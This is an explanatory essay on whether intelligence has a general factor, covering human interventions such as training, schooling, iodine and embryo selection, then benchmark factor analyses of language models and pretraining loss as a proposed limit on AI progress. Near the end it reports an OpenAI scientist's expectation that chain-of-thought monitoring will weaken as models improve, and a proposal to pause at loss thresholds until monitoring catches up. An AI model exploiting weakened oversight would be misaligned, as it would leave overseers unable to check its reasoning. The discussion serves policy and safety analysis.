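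Without a comparison group, training can appear to raise intelligence when it has not. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (2017), adults aged 18 to 40 spent six weeks on online training of either working memory or processing speed, while another group did no training. Several intelligence test scores rose, but they rose about equally in all the groups, including the untrained one, because people had got better at tests they had seen before.

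*Reliable gains?* argues that many trials of transfer to fluid intelligence were too small to be informative. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations. Smaller trials can miss a real benefit or produce a large apparent one by chance. Pooling the trials reduces this problem, though it can't exclude a gain of a point or so. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024) draws on a broader analysis that combined earlier meta-analyses, and finds no support for claims that cognitive training improves unrelated abilities.

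Someone can get much better at a memory task without getting a better memory. In a famous case from 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues had a student practise repeating strings of digits for more than 200 hours, and the longest string the student could repeat grew from 7 digits to 79. The student, a keen runner, had learned to group the digits into running times, but could still repeat only about six letters.

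These results count against the idea that a few hours of practice can strengthen a general process used in many tests. They don't rule out such a process, because the exercises may have taught people only tricks for doing those exercises.

### Early-childhood programmes

Programmes for very young children last much longer than memory training and change more of a child's life. The best known is the Perry Preschool project, which began in Michigan in 1962 and assigned 123 poor children with low IQs to either a preschool or a comparison group. At age 5, the children who had attended the preschool were more than ten IQ points ahead, but by age 10 they had no lead. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob note that gains from targeted programmes have tended to fade, while gains from extra years of ordinary schooling are still detectable in old age.

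They suggest this is because longer schooling changes what happens afterwards, for example by leading to more demanding jobs, which keep the abilities in use. This would fit the mutualism model, in which practice alone produces only a temporary rise. It would also explain why a more intensive programme, the Abecedarian project in North Carolina, did somewhat better. The project provided full-time care and teaching from infancy to age 5, and its participants still led by between four and five IQ points at 21. However, the size of that lead is uncertain because the project started with only 111 children.

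As adults, the Perry children also earned more and had fewer arrests than the comparison group, although their IQ advantage had disappeared. The project would have looked like a failure if judged only by test scores at age 10. A programme can therefore improve people's lives without a lasting rise in IQ, and a rise in IQ from drilling may bring few other benefits.

### Iodine deficiency

Iodine deficiency is one of the clearest cases of a single cause affecting many abilities. The thyroid needs iodine to make hormones that guide brain growth, and a severe shortage during pregnancy can leave a child with a lifelong intellectual disability. In 1994, Nico Bleichrodt and Marise Born combined studies comparing groups with and without a deficiency and found an average difference of 13.5 IQ points. Some of this gap may have other causes, since places without enough iodine are often poor and remote.

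Michael Zimmermann and colleagues (2006) gave either iodised oil or a placebo to 310 iodine-deficient children in Albania, aged 10 to 12. After about six months, the children given iodine had improved more than the placebo group on four of seven tests, including tests of pattern completion and speed. No one had taught them anything related to the tests, so drilling can't explain the result.

But a gain on four tests out of seven does not prove that g rose, and iodine helps only people who lack it. In a country where everyone uses iodised salt, eating more iodine won't make anyone cleverer, and iodine explains almost none of the differences between people's scores. Like the glasses for the short-sighted class, iodine removes an obstacle, and once the shortage is gone, something else limits performance.

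### The Flynn effect

During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points per decade in many countries. This rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in the 1980s. Ordinary IQ scores don't show it because test makers keep resetting the average to 100, so researchers have to give people an old test or compare the raw scores of different generations.

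The figures are hard to take literally. At three points per decade, an average person from a century ago would score about 70 on today's scale, low enough to suggest a possible intellectual disability. Yet such people ran farms, businesses and governments. Flynn doubted that intelligence had risen as much as the scores. He thought modern schooling and work had accustomed people to the abstract classification and hypothetical reasoning that the tests require.

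Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied the strict check to five intelligence tests that different generations had taken. If only the underlying abilities had risen, people with equal abilities should do equally well on each part of a test, whatever their generation. They generally did not. Some parts had become easier or harder relative to the others, so a rise in the underlying abilities could not account for all the gains, and the same total score meant something different in different generations.

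This doesn't prove that g stayed the same. Better nutrition could have raised it by a few points while familiarity with abstract puzzles added many more. But Ritchie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found scores had risen most on the tests with the lowest loadings on g, the reverse of what a rise in g should produce. Since the 1990s, the changes have also differed in size and even direction between countries and between abilities, which would not happen if a single quantity were going up or down.

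### Rats bred to run mazes

Breeding is another way to change ability, and it might have wider effects than training because genes act throughout an animal's development. In 1927 the psychologist Robert Tryon began breeding rats for their ability to learn a maze with 17 dead ends. Hall (1951) describes the procedure in *The Genetics of Behavior*. Each rat ran the maze 19 times, and its score was the number of dead ends it entered. Tryon started with 142 ordinary rats, mated the best performers from the best litters with each other, and did the same with the worst. After about seven generations, the scores of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats hardly overlapped.

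The psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode later found that students told that ordinary rats were bright got slightly better results from them. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a summary on the writer Gwern's website, explains that this effect can't account for Tryon's results because a machine delivered his rats to the maze and recorded their errors, and because the difference between his strains was far larger than any the students produced.

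But when the psychologist Lloyd Searle gave both strains a wide range of tests in 1949, the dull rats did as well as the bright ones, or better, on several other learning tasks. The bright rats were more eager for food, the reward in Tryon's maze, and less eager to escape from water. The dull rats were more frightened of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Tryon had apparently bred for a combination of appetite, temperament and habits that suited one maze.

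Other experiments support the same conclusion. Hall describes one in which rats were put in a maze with no solution. The bright rats mostly tried rules based on position, while the dull rats tried rules based on what they could see. Relying on position would help in a maze that required a memorised series of turns, but not in one where a light marked the right door. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reports that about equal numbers of bright and dull rats succeeded in a well-known test of whether rats can work out a shortcut. This is weak evidence, though, because most later experiments with that maze did not find that rats took the shortcut.

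The narrow result is compatible with a general factor in rodents. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes 56 mice in which that factor accounted for only 38 percent of the differences across five learning tasks, so breeding on one task mostly selects for other things. A breeder who wanted generally clever animals would have to select on the average of many different tasks.

### Choosing among embryos

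Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from, and companies now offer to rank them by polygenic score. Clinics can already get tests meant to identify embryos likely to be "intelligent" (Ishii, 2026, *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*). According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026), professional societies have warned that such screening is not ready for use.

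The expected gain depends on how well the score predicts IQ and on how much the embryos differ. Suppose a score accounts for 5 percent of the variance in IQ. One standard deviation of the score then corresponds to 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 IQ points. Among embryos from the same parents, the standard deviation of the score is only about 0.71 times as large as among unrelated people, which corresponds to 2.4 points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is, on average, 1.54 of these standard deviations above the family's mean, so the expected gain is about 3.6 points.

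| Share of IQ variance the score predicts | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 percent | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 15 percent | 4.8 points | 6.3 points | 7.7 points |

In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing an embryo with the scores then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo. In 2024, The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, claimed an average gain of more than six points from choosing among ten embryos. That would require a score that predicts about 15 percent of the variance, three times the share in the table's first row. Going from ten embryos to twenty adds only about a fifth to the gain, so better scores help more than extra embryos.

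A score predicts differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, but all these figures assume it predicts both equally well. Parents pass on genes and also provide a home, so some variants predict a child's IQ only because they go with a favourable upbringing, which every embryo of the same couple would share. Lee and Morris say that a score for intelligence has 80 percent of its usual effect within families, which would reduce a promised gain of 6.3 points to about 5.

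An average gain is also a poor predictor of one child's IQ. Siblings typically differ a good deal in IQ, mostly for reasons the genetic score doesn't capture. Even if selection raised IQ by the full 6.3 points on average, about one in four chosen children would still score below the average of all the children the couple could have had. Karavani and colleagues studied height in large families and found that the child with the highest genetic score usually wasn't the tallest.

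Side effects are harder to estimate. Many genetic variants affect several traits, so choosing an embryo by predicted IQ also changes the child's risks of other conditions. Londono-Correa and colleagues found that different mental abilities can have opposite genetic links with the same psychiatric condition, so the risks may depend on which tests went into the score. But the parents would be choosing among embryos they could have had anyway, so unexpected harms are less likely than with a new drug or an edited gene, at least when the gain is only a few points.

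Embryo selection is more likely than memory training to produce a general gain. The genetic correlations between mental tests are typically above 0.6, so choosing an embryo for one ability should also raise the others, though by less. If two abilities are equally heritable and have a genetic correlation of 0.6, selecting for a five-point gain in one should raise the other by about three points. This prediction holds whether the variants act on a common cause or on separate abilities that later help one another, so a broad gain would not show which explanation is right. It is still only a prediction. *Foretelling the Future* (2025) notes that most of the evidence on embryo screening comes from models rather than from the children born after it, and the oldest of those children are still too young to have their adult abilities measured.

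## Whether AI systems have a general factor, and what it would show

AI developers can change their models far more freely than anyone can change a person's brain. If all of a model's scores depended on one general ability, developers could concentrate on raising it. Researchers have looked for such an ability with the method Spearman used on schoolboys. They collect different models' scores on a set of benchmarks, then analyse how the scores on each benchmark correlate with those on the others across models.

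### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text), accounted for 82 percent of the variance. They concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". But they had almost as many tasks as models, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. The factors also correlated with one another (0.22 to 0.51), so there could still be a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy.

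A year later, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong factor in a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Every correlation among the 12 tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four narrower abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but the statistical model that included them gave negative variances, which are impossible. They found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

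Some of the extra strength comes from the tests. A typical test in this battery had about 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, and longer tests give more reliable scores. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and a narrow set of tests tends to produce higher correlations. Ilić and Gignac hesitated to call the factor intelligence. A model may do well because it learned similar material in training, in which case the factor reflects achievement.

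Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how similarly benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If mathematics, coding and reasoning were unrelated abilities, the second figure would be much lower than the first. But some pairs had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are unreliable.

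The clearest recent result comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Every benchmark loaded on this factor above 0.76. A single score therefore summarises a model's results well, at least for the kinds of task benchmark makers have chosen.

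### Removing the effect of time

Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 16, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Among children of the same age, the correlation is much weaker. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats a model from 2020 on almost every benchmark, so scores on different benchmarks will correlate strongly across models from both years, even if the abilities they test are largely unrelated.

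David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tried to remove this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The paper covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance on each benchmark. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below the line.

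With the trend removed, the first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variance, and all ten correlations remained positive. A model that scored above the trend for its release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others. This is good evidence that the factor isn't only a product of general progress. But companies often release a large model and a smaller one on the same day, and the larger one is usually better at most things, a difference that adjusting for the date doesn't remove.

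### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell as companies began to specialise. He grouped the models into four periods and used the four benchmarks with the most complete data, leaving out graduate-level science. For the two periods where he could calculate it, the table also gives the share of variance that the first component would exceed only 5 percent of the time if the benchmarks were unrelated.

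| Period | Models | Share of variance in first component | Share that unrelated scores would rarely exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | – |

The last figure is the most striking and the least reliable. Four unrelated benchmarks scored on only four models would give a first component of around 60 percent on average, because scores from so few models can easily correlate by chance. With three models the average would be above 70 percent, so the rise from the first period to the second is doubtful too. Krakauer acknowledges that nobody can test the last period statistically. That period includes models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. He suggests that a second factor separates these from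 models that rely more on recall, but no second factor passed his test in any group of models large enough to check.

The better evidence for a decline comes from comparing the two middle periods on all five benchmarks, with seven models in each. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer attributes the drop to real differences in how companies were building their models, but it could also happen if the later models were more alike in overall ability.

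Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general part and a specific part, and the specific part has a variance of 1. If the general part has a variance of 9, any two benchmarks correlate 0.9, and the first component of five benchmarks accounts for 92 percent of the variance. If the general part varies less among later models, with a variance of 2.5, the correlations fall to 0.71 and the first component to 77 percent, even though general ability works the same way as before. In the actual data, the later models' average score was 80 percent, up from 59, and scores near 100 have less room to differ. The evidence for a decline is therefore tentative, and the data end before the 2026 models.

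Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative once the first component is subtracted, which Krakauer interprets as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself makes correlations negative. With two equally weighted benchmarks, a model's remainder on one is exactly the negative of its remainder on the other, so the remainders always correlate −1. With five benchmarks of about equal weight, as here, the remaining correlations average about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

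The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53. These correlations suggest two narrower groups of abilities below the general factor, much like the broad abilities in Carroll's hierarchy.

### Model size

Larger models generally do better, so the general factor might only be a measure of size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that it is. The paper covers 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks, from logic puzzles to sarcasm detection. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared and rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). When Kearns included size in the statistical model and allowed for guessing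 and for scores levelling off, two factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41 and 36 percent.

Kearns's claim that the general factor is illusory is stronger than his results support. A version of his analysis that allowed for guessing and levelling off but contained no information about size gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 percent, so size can't be what made the dominant factor disappear. His factors were also free to correlate with one another, and correlated factors can divide up a general factor without removing it, as Thurstone's axes showed. When Kearns adjusted the raw scores for size, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains just part of the general factor.

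The factor could still be real if it were closely linked to model size. Developers can increase size while keeping the rest of the design the same. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment in which Google researchers built versions of PaLM 2 with between 3.9 and 16.1 billion parameters. The larger versions did better across 27 benchmarks, although the gains were steadier on some than on others. This is much stronger evidence of causation than the correlation between brain volume and IQ, because the researchers chose the sizes themselves.

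Greater size doesn't raise every ability equally, however. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to individual questions from over 4,000 models on six benchmarks. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the data best. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor and an extra 0.52 on the factor specific to a knowledge benchmark, but almost no change on the factor specific to following instructions. A developer who only made models larger would improve most scores, with an additional gain in knowledge.

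### How models differ from human test-takers

People who take IQ tests have brains with nearly the same structure, and nobody designed those brains to do well on the tests. Developers choose a model's size, training data and methods, often with particular benchmarks in mind. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample ranged from about 100 million parameters to more than 80 billion. A group of people whose brains varied as much would probably also have a stronger general factor. The percentage of variance that the general factor explains therefore depends heavily on which models a researcher includes, and a figure of 75 percent, though higher than the human one, doesn't show that AI is more general than people.

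Models are also less independent than people are. Many of the thousands on public leaderboards are altered copies of a few originals, or mixtures of several. Hardy and colleagues warn that treating each as a separate individual makes results look more precise than they are. Even models from competing companies learn from much the same internet text. If that text contains plenty of both law and chemistry, a model that learns more of it will do better in both subjects, even if knowing law doesn't help with chemistry.

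The same test can also be hard for people and models for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models pattern puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices. The models did better when the patterns were text than when they were pictures. People get about 81 percent of the picture puzzles right, but the nine people who tried the text version got only about 44 percent. In another test, the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without needlessly searching the same box again. People mainly struggled to remember where they had looked. Several models had a full record of their moves but still scored close to zero on the hardest picture version.

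Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tests were hard for each model with which were hard for people. The agreement was about as strong as that between people for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but close to zero or negative for the other eight models. The human sample was tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that a factor found among models measures what g measures in people.

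A general factor also can't show what happens inside a single model. Suppose ten companies each sell a system made of three separate programs, for mathematics, coding and translation. The richest company hires the best engineers for all three, and the poorest can afford only beginners. Because of these differences in money, the three scores will correlate almost perfectly across companies, even though the programs share no parts and improving one does nothing for the others.

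Factor analysis can also miss a general reasoning mechanism if it is equally good in every model, just as eyesight explains no differences in a class of equally short-sighted children. To find out whether one mechanism serves many tasks, researchers have to change something inside a model and see which abilities change with it.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately. They improve them all because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

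Some AI systems have had a single narrow skill, while others have had a broader range of abilities. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the benchmark results of models released up to late 2025. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second was barely distinguishable from chance. It was high for models that were good at using computers and completing long tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on models that carry out tasks by themselves,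 and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics then.

Epoch AI rightly treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It counts against the purest version of the deep world, in which a developer can raise only a single general ability. But people have particular strengths too, and the same pattern would appear if ability were partly general and some skills needed separate training.

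Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training material, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this material if any good training improved everything. But a company in a hurry might buy material for twenty industries even if training for one would eventually have helped with the others.

A better test would use a task unlike anything in the models' training. In the deep world, models with high general scores should still do well on it. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training included. The picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used are one candidate. Scores on them correlated only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, which suggests that general capability didn't carry over. But the comparison included at most ten models, so the true correlation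 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. When the researchers combined all three of their tests, in text and pictures, the correlation with the benchmark average was 0.86.

### Whether training in one domain improves others

The two worlds differ most clearly in what happens when a developer trains a model on one kind of task. In the deep world, the benefits should spread to other kinds. Comparisons of existing models suggest that they sometimes do, but that some training also makes models worse at other tasks. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). The worse language modelling makes sense, because tuning teaches a model to give useful answers instead of the most likely continuation of a text.

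Hardy and colleagues found a similar mixture in 2026. Instruction-tuned models were 1.82 higher on the factor specific to following instructions, 1.03 lower on the factor specific to a benchmark of flexible, "soft" reasoning, and slightly lower on the general factor. The difference in following instructions was very consistent, while the difference in soft reasoning varied more. However, developers decide which models to tune and how, so tuned and untuned models may differ in other ways, and these comparisons can't establish that tuning caused the differences.

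Experiments avoid this problem by training copies of the same model differently. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere compared models whose pretraining data included computer code with models pretrained only on ordinary text. Including code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to about 8 percent and knowledge of the world by about 4 percent, while coding performance rose twelvefold. Training one ability helped others, as in the mutualism model, but the others improved much less than coding did.

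Whether training in one subject improves a model's performance in others also depends on the training method. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues gave copies of one model further training on mathematics alone. Some copies learned by reinforcement, which means they tried to solve problems and the training strengthened whatever led to correct answers. Their improvement carried over well to other subjects. Other copies learned by imitating worked solutions, and these often lost some of their general abilities. If mathematics drew on a general ability that any successful training must improve, both groups should have improved in other subjects.

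These experiments used models much weaker than today's best, and transfer could be greater in models that already know more. But they show that training on the same subject matter can improve performance widely, improve it only narrowly or make it worse, so the choice between a deep and a contingent world is too simple.

### Profiles and single scores

If narrower abilities matter, a person choosing a model needs to know more than its overall score. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and summarised the results as eight skills, including understanding long documents, following instructions and graduate-level reasoning. Two of the models had almost the same rating on the voting site Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), at 1,322 and 1,316, but their skill profiles differed substantially. Someone who needed a model to summarise long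 reports could have good reason to prefer one of them despite the similar ratings.

The evidence for the eight skills is weaker than the evidence that the two models differ. Maimon and colleagues chose the number of skills partly by a rule that, as Krakauer notes, critics say finds too many factors. They also required the skills to be uncorrelated, so their analysis couldn't have produced a general factor above them. Haier pointed out the same weakness in the study that claimed to debunk IQ. Some of the groupings are also odd. One skill, called precision and fidelity, combines mathematics with judging how faithful a summary is. A profile can be useful even if its categories aren't natural, but a different set of tasks might well have produced different skills.

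Anyone who wants a single number has to decide how to calculate it. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor and compared the result with the public leaderboard, which averages benchmark scores. About 90 percent of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth were also in the top tenth on the general factor, but only one model from its top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent. A general score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which strong model is best.

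Profiles would have a clear advantage if they predicted performance on new tasks better than a total does. Kearns came close to testing this by leaving out one of the 19 tasks at a time and predicting the highest scores on it from the others. The average squared error was 1.16 with his five factors and 3.56 with model size alone, so results on other tasks predicted the scores much better than size did. A rival method that used five principal components had an error of 1.47, which was not significantly worse. But Kearns didn't try predicting the missing scores from one general score, so his experiment doesn't show how useful the extra detail in a profile is to a buyer.

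## What happens when one number is used to track and limit AI progress

Benchmark scores correlate so strongly across language models that one number can summarise a model's results fairly well. Researchers mostly use two such numbers to track how fast AI is improving. A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, and pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts unseen text. The choice between them became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow development together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that this left open how to measure the pace. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss.

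### How a capabilities index works

Averaging a model's benchmark scores would be simple but unfair, because testers run different models on different benchmarks, and a model that took only easy ones would look strong. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this with item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who answered different questions. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, it places models and benchmarks on the same scale and can estimate a model's position from any subset of the benchmarks. The formula is:

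score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 100 percent. If α is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73 percent, a second to 88 percent and a third to 95 percent.

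Suppose model A scores 73 percent on one benchmark and 27 percent on another. A's ability is then one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the second's, so the second is two units harder. Model B, tested only on the second benchmark, scores 50 percent, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore one unit more able than A and should score 88 percent on the first benchmark. With real data, a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once.

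The formula uses only differences, so Epoch AI has to choose where the scale starts and how big a point is. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An earlier version of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7. As with IQ, there is no true zero, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

The spacing between models also depends on the choice of curve. Three models that score 50, 73 and 88 percent on one benchmark are equally far apart on the logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve, which rises slowly from 0 and approaches 100 percent quickly, would make the second gap about a quarter smaller than the first. Its mirror image would make the second gap about 14 percent larger. All three curves fit the three scores perfectly. Results from many benchmarks can help choose between curves, but only if we assume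 that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

The same difficulty affects a measure that seems to have natural units. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports each model's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

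Some critics argued in 2026 that there is "no good y-axis" for AI capability. Epoch AI's index has risen in fairly straight lines while time horizons have grown exponentially, and the critics think these show nearly the same trend on different scales. If hours were the true unit of ability, a model that raised the time horizon from 5 hours to 15 would have made twice as much progress as all earlier models together. The critics also point out that people design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. The tests therefore change along with the models, and a change in the tests could look like a change in the speed of AI progress.

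This is a good argument against statements such as "progress has doubled", but it has little effect on the ranking of models. A sudden bend in a chart is also harder to dismiss than a gradual curve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Another Epoch AI analysis found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

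*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, shows that only OpenAI's models accelerated that year. Anthropic's accelerated in late 2025, though they had already passed 140 early that year. If the scale itself were uneven, every company's models should have seemed to speed up on reaching the same scores, and they didn't. The data are sparse, but they suggest that each company really did begin to improve its models faster, at a different time.

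### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text, without using benchmarks. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A probability of 100 percent gives 0, 50 percent gives 0.69, and 10 percent gives 2.3, so a lower loss means better prediction.

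overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values that OpenAI released. The last column converts each into the probability that would produce this loss if the model assigned it to every correct token.

| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
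| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Small differences in loss add up over many tokens. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.99 does.

A model's average loss per token depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 130 each. If the first splits the page into 100 tokens, its average loss is 1.3. If the second splits it into 130 smaller tokens, its average is 1.0. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Several people replied, correctly, that companies could easily adjust for this. Dividing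 the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models in the example the same result.

The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI measured its models on part of its own source code, so a company that put more code into its training data could get a lower loss without making its model better at history or French. The average also gives every token equal weight, although most are easy to predict and a few require thought. Suppose 1 percent of the tokens are hard, and a new model raises the probability of getting them right from 10 to 80 percent. The loss falls by only 0.021, the same as if the model became 2 percent better at predicting every token, including brackets and commas.

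### Pachocki's case for loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that loss nevertheless measures what matters most. He writes that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of text. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program that predicts text well can store it in less space, using short codes for tokens it predicts are likely and longer codes for the rest. Each token takes an average of 1.43 bits at a loss of 0.99 and 1.10 bits at a loss of 0.76.

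Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities mainly come from better compression, so a measure based on loss could be "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". It would work no matter how much of the research AI systems did themselves. He expects advances in pretraining to speed up further, perhaps as soon as 2027. At a loss of about 0.7, he expects abilities that perhaps nobody is testing for today. He also expects current methods of checking models to get worse, including the important method of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering.

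He therefore proposes "common limits", set by loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to reading the chain of thought. They would then agree on the next limit.

Benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up well while many of them became obsolete. Companies can also compare models released years apart by measuring their loss on the same text. But you can't tell from a model's loss what it can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI found out that mathematical breakthroughs come at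 about 0.76 by training a model with that loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore stop companies before they reached an unknown set of abilities, and nobody knows whether a model at 0.72 would already be dangerous.

### METR's analysis of the 2026 acceleration

In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

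The jump was large in large part because OpenAI had been slow before it. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements within a few months. If METR's two lines are right, the average decline from 2022 to late 2026 is about 0.04 a year, roughly double the earlier rate.

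Anthropic's curve supports this interpretation. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If Anthropic also sped up, catching up can't be the whole explanation. The two companies used different texts, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

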